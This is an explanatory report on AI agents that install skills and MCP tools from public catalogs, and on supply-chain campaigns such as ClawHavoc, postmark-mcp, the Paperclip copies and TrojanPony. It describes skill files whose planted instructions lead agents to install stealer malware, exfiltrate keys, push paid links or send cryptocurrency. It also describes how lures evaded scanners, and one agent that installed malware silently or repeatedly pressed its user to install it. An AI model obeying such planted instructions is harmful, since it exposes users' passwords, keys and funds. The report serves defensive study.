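# AI agents that install their own skills and tools: risks to oversight and to the software supply chain

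## How agents acquire skills and tools from catalogs

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, on someone's behalf. What an agent can do depends on both its model and the tools available to it. Since late 2025, many agents have been able to add tools from public collections on the internet, much as a phone adds apps from an app store. These additions consist of code and written instructions, often from strangers, and the agent uses them with whatever access it already has. This raises the old problem of trusting software other people wrote, and the newer problem of whether anyone still knows what a given agent can do.

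An agent's operator is the person or organization that deploys it and is responsible for what it may do. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, asks for approvals and runs the commands the model writes. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, combines a model and a harness for programming work. OpenClaw is a more general assistant that people run on their own machines.

### Skills, MCP servers and catalogs

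A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, which presents the format, compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. The only required file, SKILL.md, opens with a short header giving the skill's name and description. Below the header, the author describes in ordinary language what the agent should do, so writing a skill requires no programming. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the format first appeared in October 2025 and was released as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex.

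An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, introduced in November 2024. Before the protocol, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations; now each application and each tool needs to support only one common format. The server may run on the operator's machine or the publisher's. Either way, the agent calls named operations with defined parameters, such as one that takes a video's URL and returns a transcript. A skill instead supplies a page of instructions and may include a script.

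A catalog is a public registry or marketplace from which people or agents install skills, MCP servers or software packages. The best-known older example is npm, the registry of JavaScript packages. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that ClawHub, which serves users of OpenClaw, stores the skill files itself, while skills.sh only points to folders in other people's public repositories. SkillsMP, another large catalog, indexes the skill files it finds on GitHub, the code-hosting site, so a skill can be listed there without its author submitting it.

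Accounts differ slightly on how much checking these catalogs do. Li and colleagues write that the major skill marketplaces impose no mandatory security review. Holzbauer and colleagues describe ClawHub as reviewing uploads, and they found that all three marketplaces they studied used automatic scanners, which inspect a skill or package and return a verdict on whether it is safe. The catalogs show users these verdicts as information, however, which is a weaker safeguard than refusing to publish. ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier format that OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, had to pass automated and human review before publication, and their code ran entirely on the provider's servers. Few developers or users adopted them. The formats that replaced them are easier to write for and less strict in nearly every respect that matters for security.

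### One request in five steps

Suppose a person asks an agent on her laptop to summarize a recorded lecture. The model handles text well, but the laptop has no software for transcribing speech. Nothing goes wrong in this example.

The agent or the person first *finds* an item by searching a catalog for something like "video transcript". For skills.sh, this takes one command in an install tool that the web-hosting company Vercel released alongside the catalog (*Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem*). The results include a skill named "video-summary".

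Choosing a skill or tool can be hard because several may be advertised for the same task. A catalog page typically shows the instructions, the number of installs, the number of "stars" GitHub users have given the repository, and the date the item first appeared. Few people who want one lecture summarized will read the instructions for five options.

*Installing* a skill means copying a folder. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the user approves only the copying. Vercel's tool can place the folder inside one project or in the user's own directory, where all her projects can use it. The video skill also needs a speech-recognition package. That package is a dependency, which is another skill, package or service that an installed item requires. The package's own requirements are transitive dependencies of the skill.

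The agent then has to *load the instructions*, which it does in stages. At startup, the harness places only the name and description of every installed skill in the model's context, the text the model has in view. Moltchat Agent Commons' *Agent Skills specification (SKILL.md format, verbatim)*, a reprint of the standard, estimates that these take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or piece of a word) and recommends keeping the full instructions below 5,000. When a request arrives, the model compares it with the descriptions. Li and colleagues write this comparison as a function r(q, m), where q is the request and m is the name and description. If the model judges the skill relevant, r equals 1 and the agent opens the whole SKILL.md. It loads supplementary files only if the instructions refer to them. An agent can therefore have hundreds of skills available while keeping only their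 names and descriptions in context, but the first selection relies entirely on text the skill's author wrote.

Last, the agent *runs the code*. Following the skill's instructions, it runs a bundled script on the lecture file, and the model writes the summary from the transcript the script returns. The model doesn't need to read the script. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, citing a PDF skill whose script extracts form fields without either the script or the PDF entering the context. Li and colleagues see a drawback, because the agent gets a result without seeing what produced it, and if the script also did something else, such as reading a different file, the output may not show it.

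### Who makes the decision

The steps are the same whoever carries them out, but the chances for a person to object are not.

In the simplest arrangement, a person searches for a skill, picks one and types the install command. The agent gets involved only when it loads the skill's instructions. Anthropic's advice, which fits this case, is to install skills only from trusted sources and to read the files of any others, paying particular attention to dependencies and to instructions that connect the agent to outside addresses.

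In another arrangement, the agent proposes a skill and a person confirms the installation. Vercel's *find-skills*, a skill for finding other skills, is used when a user asks how to do something or whether the agent can do it. It directs the agent to look at the skills.sh leaderboard, run a search if the leaderboard has nothing suitable, check the quality of the results and present the best ones with their purpose, source and install count. If the user accepts the agent's offer to install, the agent runs the install command with options that install for the whole user account and skip confirmation prompts.

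By August 2026 find-skills had about three million installs, according to the security company Mondoo, which flagged the skill as potentially malicious. Mondoo objected mainly to two options, one that installs a skill for the whole account and one that turns off the install tool's confirmation prompt. The flag looks too strong, because the instructions have the agent ask before it installs, and installing for the whole account makes a skill available more widely but gives it no new rights on the machine. The complaint about the prompt still has some merit, because ordinary code produces the prompt every time. With the prompt off, whether the agent pauses depends on the model following written instructions, which models mostly do, and on whatever approval the harness requires for commands.

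The user relies on the quality checks when approving an install. Under these checks, the agent should prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs, be cautious below 100, distrust repositories with fewer than 100 stars and give more credit to official sources such as Anthropic and Microsoft. The catalog includes a copy of find-skills from a different publisher. Its page, skills.sh's *find-skills*, shows 1,300 installs and 119 stars, so the copy meets both numerical thresholds. There is no sign that the copy does any harm, but its install and star counts would be the same if someone had changed a line in it yesterday.

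In the remaining arrangement, the agent installs alone. There is less public evidence of this than the amount of discussion would suggest. One audit on skills.sh covers a skill that searches the catalog, installs what it finds and reads the new instructions. The audit rates the risk as medium because the fetched text can change the agent's behavior, but it is unclear from the audit whether a person is asked at any point. Holzbauer and colleagues remark that agents might also discover skills by themselves, for example while reading Moltbook, a discussion site for bots. However, an agent doesn't need special software to install alone. If an operator lets the harness run commands without approval and leaves the agent to work overnight, "propose and confirm" becomes "install alone" because nobody is present to confirm.

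### What a package catalog does not have

A developer who installs a package from npm lets a stranger's code run on her machine. Attackers have long exploited this through supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they chose to install or update. The ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub in early 2026 used this method with skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates packages, MCP servers and skills the same on code execution (full) and vetting (minimal). The ratings differ on timing and autonomy. A package loads at installation and makes no decisions, whereas a skill loads in the middle of a task, when the model finds it relevant, and the agent then continues with little supervision.

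*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second study with the same lead author, gives two reasons why skills are a separate problem. The first is that they run with privileges the user has already granted, though this is also true of many packages. The second reason is better. Plain sentences in a skill can do damage, because an agent that loads the skill routinely acts on them, whereas hostile text in a package's documentation has traditionally been harmless until a person acted on it.

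This matters for prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Li and colleagues compare skills with database queries. A well-built query keeps the command separate from the user's input, so the database cannot run a customer's name as a command. Skills lack this separation. The whole SKILL.md consists of instructions, written in the same natural language as the data the agent works on, and no formal mark lets a harness distinguish a legitimate instruction from a planted one. MCP keeps part of the separation because its tools take typed parameters, but the text a tool returns still enters the model's context.

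Both the sentences and the scripts then draw on the session's ambient authority, meaning the access that the session already has and that anything loaded into it can use. Pandey and colleagues note that installing a skill creates no new privileges but lets the skill direct an agent that already has them. The video skill needs only to read one file and write another, but if the session also holds a key to the company's cloud storage, the skill can use that key, whether or not its author ever thought of it. How much a skill can access depends on the deployment. According to Li and colleagues, the same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's programming interface but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional isolation. An author can list tools in the skill's header, but the standard does not require a harness to restrict the skill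 to that list.

### How fast the catalogs grew

Growth figures for skills circulate widely, usually without their scope, which matters because the catalogs count different things. In December 2025, about two months after the format appeared, the first of the two studies led by Yi Liu collected 15,082 skills from SkillsMP. The second collected 73,193 from the same catalog in January 2026, nearly five times as many. Over the same month, the count for skills.rest, another catalog both teams crawled, fell from 27,365 to 25,187, so the increase at SkillsMP should not be generalized to all catalogs.

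A broader count for March 2026, by Holzbauer and colleagues, combined ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and a search of GitHub, and found 238,180 unique skills after removing exact duplicates. For *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to SkillsMP on 6 June and downloaded 1,434,046 of the 1,640,440 skills it listed. The June listing was about 22 times the size of the January crawl.

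None of these numbers measures use. SkillsMP counts files in public repositories, so a file that its author wrote for one project and forgot counts as much as a popular tool. The closest measure of use is the install counter of skills.sh. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dashboard with 24.3 million cumulative installs across 90,368 skills at the end of March. Even if many files are abandoned and many installs are repeats, the catalogs hold more skills than any human team could read.

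### Three questions for an operator

An operator who has oversight of an agent that installs its own skills and tools knows what they approved, can see what is installed now, and can undo any installation.

Li and colleagues define a consent gap between what a user approves and what a skill receives. The user approves the actions declared in the skill's description and header, plus any other text she read at the time, but the skill receives access to every action open to the agent. The approval also carries over to every later session. Because it attaches to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its text, an author can rewrite the instructions after installation without needing new approval. In the lecture example, the operator agreed to one summary, but her agent can now transcribe any recording on the laptop, in this session or a later one. This is a mild case of capability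 creep, which is growth in what an agent can do beyond what its operator approved or intended, and it occurred without an attacker.

Ordinary software has tools for identifying exactly what is installed. Pinning fixes an installed item to one exact version. A lock file records the exact version of every installed component, usually with a fingerprint computed from its contents, and a bill of materials is a machine-readable list of everything an item contains or depends on. Skills mostly lack the information needed for such records. Jia and colleagues found a version number in only 20% of the skills they downloaded, and 59% shared a name with at least one other skill, nearly always one with different contents. Installation makes a copy, so the link to the original repository can also be lost. An operator who finds a folder named "video-summary" may therefore be unable to tell which "video-summary"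 it is. Checking the source is not always possible either, since 7,353 of the 42,447 skills in the December 2025 crawl of SkillsMP and skills.rest pointed to repositories that no longer existed.

Deleting a skill's folder may not be enough to undo its installation. Many agents read standing instructions at startup from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and a skill that can write to the disk can edit those files. The edits then affect sessions that never load the skill, and they remain after the skill is deleted. Withdrawing a bad item from a catalog does not remove the copies on users' machines or in other people's repositories. The operator also has no control over anything a script has already sent to an outside server. In the lecture summary example, removing the skill and its speech-recognition package would probably be enough, provided the operator knows that the agent installed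 both.

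## The ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub

The developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that takes requests through ordinary chat apps. It was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot, and both names appear in reports from early 2026. People connect it to their email, calendars and notes, and extend it with skills from ClawHub, its official catalog.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that in early February 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub. This rule could delay an attacker by a week, but it did not verify publishers' identities or limit how many skills one account could upload. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious open-source software, dates the first harmful skill to 27 January in *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). The group counted 28 such skills up to 29 January, and a far larger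 wave followed between 31 January and 2 February. A single account, hightower6eu, published 354 malicious skills.

### What Koi Security found

Koi Security, which sells tools for checking the software employees install, named the campaign. Its report *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with an OpenClaw agent called Alex. They found 341 malicious skills and assigned 335 of them to one campaign because the tactics were nearly identical. Koi wrote the report in the agent's voice, which is best read as a stylistic device, but Yomtov checked every finding and the company published the names of all 341 skills. On 2 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal independently reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in its *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

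"One campaign" here means shared methods and servers. Nobody has shown that one person or group was behind all of it. *ClawHavoc*, by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy (Antiy CERT), does not determine how the uploading accounts were related.

The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. About a third of the campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 28 as automatic updaters. Another 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's install tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Many were copies of one skill with a few random characters added to the name. Koi's list includes 29 versions of "youtube-summarize" alone, so the person in the earlier example who wanted a recorded lecture summarized could easily have come across one. Download counts would not have warned her, because OpenSourceMalware found the hightower6eu skills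 among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

### The false prerequisite

A typical ClawHavoc skill came with long, professional-looking documentation. Antiy CERT counted 500 to 700 lines in such files and thought an AI model had probably written them. Most of the text described a plausible function, such as tracking a wallet or summarizing videos. A prerequisites section listed a helper program to install before using the skill, but the program was malware and the skill did not need it.

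On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive. The password prevented antivirus scanners from looking inside, and the instructions gave it to the user. On a Mac, the instructions sent the user to a text-sharing site to copy a command that, when run, fetched the malware from the attackers' server. Koi Security identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent to criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, documents, the keys developers use to log in to other machines, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. OpenSourceMalware judged its sample to be a new strain of a different program, NovaStealer, but the two accounts list much the same stolen data.

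In this method, which security researchers call ClickFix, the attacker gives a person a reason to run a harmful command herself. It relies on no flaw in OpenClaw or the operating system, so there was nothing to patch. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out in *OpenClaw's Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* that the text-sharing sites also let the attackers replace the malware without editing the published skill. An operator who had pinned the skill and recorded its fingerprint would have seen an unchanged text file throughout.

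### Who was deceived, the person or the agent

The accounts differ on whether the false prerequisite was meant for the user or the agent. Koi Security describes a person who reads the documentation and follows it, and Antiy CERT writes that the attack avoided downloads by OpenClaw itself. Unit 42 describes the same kind of text as an instruction to the agent. Both descriptions can be right, because a person may read SKILL.md on the catalog page and the model reads it when it loads the skill, so the attackers did not have to choose between them.

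The security company Trend Micro studied a variant in which the skill called for a program named OpenClawCLI and linked to a website that offered it. OpenClaw opened the site, fetched the installation instructions and followed them if the model decided to. With Claude Opus 4.5, the model recognized the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, an older model, the agent either installed the program silently or repeatedly asked the user to install the "driver", so that the deceptive request came from the user's own assistant rather than an unfamiliar website. The comparison covers only one lure and two models, so it can't establish how often agents fall for such text, but it shows that the choice of model could determine whether an installation went ahead.

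An agent could start the infection alone, but the next step targeted the person at the computer. The Mac samples that Antiy CERT examined opened a fake system dialog asking for the computer's password, which would give the malware higher privileges.

Three of the six skills that Koi left out of the main campaign worked without any false instruction. Two offered search tools for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The search code worked, but a line hidden among hundreds of others gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. The third, "rankaj", posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which held its keys for paid AI services, to an outside address. Here the person's mistake was to trust the publisher, and the agent simply ran a script it had no need to read. (The other three asked for a false "AuthTool" and used the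 same server as the 335, so OpenSourceMalware reasonably treats them as an early wave of ClawHavoc.)

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that changed what an agent would do the next time it started. Reading the prerequisites carefully would not protect a user from these skills.

### Why the counts differ

Within two weeks, several totals for malicious skills on ClawHub were circulating. SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, reported 472, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub's AI Plugin Ecosystem*. Antiy reported 1,184.

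| Malicious skills | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi Security | All 2,857 skills listed at the time of the first audit |
| 472 | SlowMist, in Crowdfund Insider | Skills named in alerts to SlowMist's clients |
| 824 | Koi Security | Koi's running total on 16 February, when ClawHub had passed 10,700 skills |
| 1,184 | Antiy CERT | Packages in ClawHub's "historical repository" up to 5 February |

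Antiy's count of 1,184 is higher than Koi's 824 mainly because Koi began with the skills available when it looked, while Antiy counted malicious packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those since removed. The difference doesn't reflect growth in the campaign, since Antiy's count is eleven days older than Koi's.

Antiy CERT counted 1,184 packages, 798 more than the 386 skills OpenSourceMalware had listed, and three accounts make up 773 of the difference. OpenSourceMalware had attributed 354 skills to hightower6eu, while Antiy attributed 677 to it. Antiy also counted 390 from sakaen736jih and 60 from moonshine-100rze, neither of which was on the earlier list. Antiy records version numbers but does not explain whether it counts a second version of a skill as a second package, so 1,184 may overstate the number of distinct skills.

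OpenSourceMalware explains in *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* that a public GitHub repository served in effect as a backup of ClawHub's catalog. When the ClawHub team removed a skill from the catalog, the copy in the repository stayed, which preserved a full upload history. This was useful for anyone reconstructing the campaign, and Antiy's phrase "historical repository" suggests that Antiy took its count from there. However, people who copied the repository for their own use also received the malware.

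SlowMist's figure of 472 is harder to interpret. The alerts covered affected skills and their associated addresses and fingerprints, but Crowdfund Insider does not report how many skills SlowMist searched or whether it counted deleted ones. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the state of the catalog on any particular day, though it is reasonable as a measure of what SlowMist warned its clients about.

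The later totals don't show what share of ClawHub's skills was malicious at any one time. Antiy found 3,498 skills on ClawHub after the first removals, when most of the 1,184 malicious skills were already gone, so dividing 1,184 by 3,498 would wrongly suggest that a third of the catalog was malicious. Koi's first audit does give a true share, about 12% of the skills listed at the time, but nearly all of those malicious skills came from one burst of uploads. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit covering roughly the same period, judged only 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious.

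### From a reporting button to automatic scanning

Steinberger's first public measure was a button for reporting skills. According to documentation quoted by The Hacker News, a signed-in user could have 20 active reports at a time, and ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three different users had reported it. This suits a catalog with an occasional bad upload. Hiding all 335 ClawHavoc skills would have taken 1,340 reports, or 67 users each using all 20 of their reports at once. The attackers could also publish another copy faster than four people could notice the last one.

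Manual removal was uneven. OpenSourceMalware contacted the ClawHub team several times and found most of the skills still in the public repository on 3 February. Two days later, Antiy CERT could still download all 60 packages from moonshine-100rze.

Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates the announcement of automatic scanning to 7 February. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub bundles the files of each published skill, computes a fingerprint and looks for an existing verdict at VirusTotal. If there is none, it uploads the whole bundle, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarizes what they do. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, in case a clean one has become malicious.

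This was an improvement because the catalog could now block a skill's distribution instead of only showing a label. OpenClaw acknowledged that a skill can still use ordinary language to direct an agent to do something harmful, which leaves no virus for a scanner to match.

Attackers were exploiting a similar gap almost immediately. By 9 February, OpenSourceMalware had found 40 skills, from two accounts, that passed scans because they contained no malicious code. Instead, each had one added line telling the user to install OpenClawCLI, the same lure that Trend Micro studied, from an outside website that led to the malware. All 40 skills pointed to the same address, so Vercel, which hosted the website, disabled them all by taking it down.

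### What got past the scanners

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan, were the main screening tools. It found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked.

Two of them used the method described in Koi's report, with a different server and password-stealing program. An account published them on 17 May as assistants for TradingView, a financial markets service, and both contained the old false prerequisite with a link to a text-sharing site. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. Missing them was less forgivable than missing the 40 skills in February, because the pattern had been public for more than three months and more than 300 examples were available for testing a scanner.

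A third skill, "omnicogg", carried the original Atomic Stealer lure at the top of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. The security company JFrog had disclosed the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. Better detection would not have helped, because nobody had acted on the published warning.

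The remaining two skills had the agent itself carry out the scheme. The publisher of "Money-radar" presented it as an adviser on banks, brokerages and crypto exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the links in that list. The publisher earned a commission from the links, and by editing the list he could change what other people's agents recommended at any time, without touching the installed skill. The skill stole nothing from the user's computer, but it passed off paid advertising as the agent's own judgment.

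"Letssendit" contained instructions for agents to send their cryptocurrency to a wallet that the scheme's organizer controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the organizer would buy a new token at its lowest price before allocating any to them. The token would then go on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real interest, and the organizer could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme. The instructions are good evidence of what the publisher intended, but they show little about what he achieved, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many agents took part or how much anyone lost.

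In both cases, the agent followed its instructions without any malware. Unit 42 recommends monitoring a skill's outside connections and comparing them with its documentation. That would help against a hidden backdoor, but money-radar's instructions openly named the site it contacted. To catch it, a reviewer would have to read those instructions and ask who benefited from the links.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that the chip company NVIDIA would help screen skills by running its own analysis tool on every skill and documenting what each one does. Unit 42 does not report how many skills it checked, so the failure rate of the earlier screening cannot be calculated from the five it missed. Unit 42's findings are also not fully independent of the commercial interests behind the first audit, because Palo Alto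 Networks now lists Koi's product among its own and recommends it in Unit 42's report.

### Victims and losses

Download figures are often the closest available estimate of the number of victims. OpenSourceMalware reported that hightower6eu had almost 7,000 downloads by early February, and Antiy CERT recorded 14,285 for the 60 moonshine-100rze packages. The number of infected computers could be much lower, because one person can download several copies, researchers download skills to study them, and a ClawHavoc skill usually did no harm until someone also installed the false prerequisite.

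None of these investigations confirmed a number of infections. A timeline at the end of Antiy's report places infections on Windows and Mac computers by 30 January, before the main wave of uploads, but Antiy labels the timeline as AI-generated and gives no source for the claim. Koi, Antiy, OpenSourceMalware and Unit 42 identify no individual victim and give no amount of money lost. Crypto News Navigator's *ClawHub hosts AI agent skills enabling supply chain attacks* says only that the attack "may be stealing credentials".

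The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. A stolen password leaves no trace on the computer it came from, and someone whose wallet is emptied months later may never connect the loss to a video-summarizing skill. The attackers also kept using the method, which suggests the campaign was paying for itself. More than three months after Koi exposed the original Atomic Stealer server, Unit 42 found it still active, with new skills pointing to it. However, renting the malware cost little and uploading skills was free, so a few victims might have been enough to cover the costs.

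Deleting the skill was not enough for anyone who had run the false prerequisite. Antiy CERT advises users to change the passwords and keys of all accounts connected to OpenClaw. That advice is too narrow, because the malware also copied passwords for other accounts saved in the browser. According to Unit 42, some of the false updaters set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers' server after the skill was gone. The computer of a user who removed such a skill when the news broke in February could therefore still have been under the attackers' control.

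## Copied skills that carried malware: the skills.sh and TrojanPony campaigns

The ClawHavoc skills pointed to malware from the day the attackers uploaded them, so a careful reader could have caught them at any time. Other attackers copy a popular tool and add the harmful part later, or hide it where few people look. An early example is postmark-mcp, an MCP server that appeared on npm in September 2025 and let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service.

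### One added line in postmark-mcp

Koi reported the package after its monitoring software flagged a change in version 1.0.16. One added line sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to an address at the publisher's domain. The recipients could not see this address. The agent could not see it either, because the tool's reply included only the message number, the intended recipient and the subject.

The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), lists version 1.0.16 as the harmful release. This fits Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), which found that the blind copy was the only notable difference between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. The package was harmless for about two days, much less time than Koi's account implies. Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work and warns that such tools can be legitimate for months. But Snyk dates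 version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and The Hacker News (2025) also dates 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi wondered whether an honest developer had run into money trouble or accepted a bribe, but two days of clean versions look more like preparation.

Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were stolen from about 300 organizations is openly a guess. It assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, little more than one week's worth at that rate. The claim that the package copied every email is also too broad, at least for version 1.0.18. In the code Snyk published, the tool for ordinary messages adds the blind copy, but the tool that sends messages from stored templates does not.

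Postmark had an MCP server on GitHub but had never published it on npm, so someone else could publish a copy there under the exact name a developer would look for, "postmark-mcp". If she had read version 1.0.15 of the copy line by line, she would have found nothing wrong, and a setup that fetched the newest version would then have moved her to 1.0.16 automatically. Pinning 1.0.15 would have protected her. Asking the running server for its version would not have revealed the update, because the code of 1.0.18 still reported 1.0.0.

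### The Paperclip copies on skills.sh

Attackers used the same method on a skill catalog the following summer. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a GitHub account, karli-paperclip, that on 2 July 2026 copied all the source code of Paperclip, a tool for coordinating AI agents. The real project belongs to the organization paperclipai. The attacker put the copy under a new organization, getpaperclipai, and registered a web address like the real one but with an extra "p".

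Paperclip comes with its own skills, so the copy had them as well. Installs of the copied skills first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, when their files still matched the originals. On 6 July the attacker added harmful code to the Paperclip program in the same repository but did not change the skills. Five days later they put a setup guide in seven places in the repository, with instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it as part of installing Paperclip.

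The instructions that Zenity Labs published tell the agent to download a program, in what looks like a routine setup step. On a Mac, the program checked 127 locations for cloud keys, database passwords, the settings of AI coding tools and similar files, then sent the contents to the attacker. Press accounts, such as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, instead describe agents receiving instructions to steal keys and passwords, which would be more conspicuous. A model that would refuse to collect its user's passwords might still follow a setup guide.

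The attacker also exploited the way agents load skills in stages. The main skill files described legitimate work, and an agent opened the setup guide only when someone wanted to install or start Paperclip. Some skills referred the agent to others, so a harmless planning skill could lead to the guide in two steps. A reviewer who read only that planning skill's SKILL.md would have found no harmful command. In the guide, the attacker described their copy as the only supported source and warned agents against the genuine npm package.

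Because skills.sh only points to other people's repositories, the attacker could change what the catalog delivered by editing their own repository. The listing kept its name and install count. On 11 July, the day the skills became harmful, they ranked eighth on the catalog's trending list.

Researchers caught the same attacker's packages much faster on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. They spotted the first, which carried a similar password-stealing program, less than two hours after it was published on 13 July, and the second, on 20 July, in less than an hour. The skills stayed up in their harmful form for 22 days. Part of the difference is that PyPI has more people and programs watching new uploads. But the packages and the skills used the same web address, so anyone who had searched the files behind skills.sh for that address after 13 July would have found the skills. Zenity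 Labs found them late on 1 August, while collecting examples for a conference talk, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing about them.

### What the 1.7 million installs count

By then the family of copied skills showed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs warns that this is a total of install events and that the number of victims is unknown. One person who installs a skill on a laptop and a work machine counts twice, and an automated build that installs it every night can count hundreds of times.

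The total of 1.7 million installs also adds together the counters of several skills in one repository. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, several of the skills had counters near 300,000 each. Such similar counts suggest that most installs included the whole set, in which case the total would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set, which is still not a count of people. The attacker may also have run many of the installs to raise the skills' rankings, since a three-day-old copy already had a skill with 2,264 installs, but Zenity Labs does not report evidence of this.

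Installing a skill did not by itself expose a user's passwords. Copies installed before 11 July and never updated had clean instructions. Users who installed a skill later were at risk mainly if their agent followed the setup guide or if they also installed the attacker's version of Paperclip. The victims could therefore be a small fraction of those who installed the skills, but each may have lost the keys to an employer's servers, so even a few hundred would be serious.

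### TrojanPony's "improved" skills

TrojanPony is the security company AIR's name for a campaign whose copied skills were harmful when the attacker published them. Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir* reports that the GitHub account 0xwilliamortiz released altered versions of popular Claude Code skills between 26 July and 1 August 2026. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports nine copied skills. One of them, "ponytail-improved", copied ponytail, a skill that pushes an agent to write as little code as possible.

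The copies did what the originals did, so a user who tried one would have been satisfied with it. They also contained a Windows program, which ran during the installation of ponytail-improved and every time the agent used the copy of agents-council. The program was the genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ under another name. The updater is harmless on its own, but it loaded an altered library from the same folder. That library installed malware called MopsStealer and set Microsoft's antivirus program to skip the folders where the malware would be stored. MopsStealer then downloaded further parts, including one that steals passwords.

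AIR counted 487 affected public repositories on 26 November. They included 413 copies of the fake skills, 20 repositories belonging to a real developer and three fake AI applications. The rest were for a fake PC version of the video game GTA VI that carried the same malware. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) gives 50 repositories for the fake game, while the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives 51, the number needed to reach 487. Tamindir's breakdown explains the difference, because it lists 50 automated copies of the fake game and, separately, the fake game itself.

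Like the install total on skills.sh, the count of 487 repositories is a poor measure of how many people were infected, because a single repository may have infected nobody or a thousand people. The 413 copies are forks, which are copies of a repository that GitHub creates under another user's account, and 125 of them are forks of ponytail-improved. Either an interested developer or a program can create a fork. Clubic reports that automated accounts made all 50 copies of the fake game in seven minutes.

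One fake copy of ponytail was still on skills.sh on 26 November, and Infobae reports that AIR saw it there again three days later. Its page showed passing results from three scanners, Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. Scanners that look for the same signs can all miss the same file, so three passes may not be three independent confirmations, though a user could easily read them that way. In June, the security firm Trail of Bits had got past all three with simple techniques. IT之家 reports that nobody had submitted the harmful files to VirusTotal, so searching there by file fingerprint would have found no earlier verdict.

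### Approval that outlived the version

In each of these cases, people ran files that differed from the ones they had trusted. The contents of postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills changed after users had accepted them, while the names stayed the same. TrojanPony's copy of ponytail was altered from the start, and developers trusted it because they had heard good things about the original.

Pinning works against the first of these. An operator who had reviewed the Paperclip skills on 8 July and kept that copy would not have received the harmful guide three days later, but someone who first installed them on 12 July would have pinned the harmful version. A pinned skill can also rely on something external that changes. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration by AIR in which a skill's effect changed after scanners had cleared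 it, although the skill stayed the same.

Catalogs could do more here than users can. A scan result or install count applies only to the files that existed at the time, so a catalog could show both for each version and reset them when the contents change. This would have lowered the Paperclip copies' ranking on 11 July. It would also annoy honest authors, who would lose their standing whenever they fixed a typo, so a catalog would probably have to reset the scan result at every change but be more lenient with the install count. A warning at every change would be easy to ignore, because skills often change for harmless reasons.

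### Popularity in place of identity

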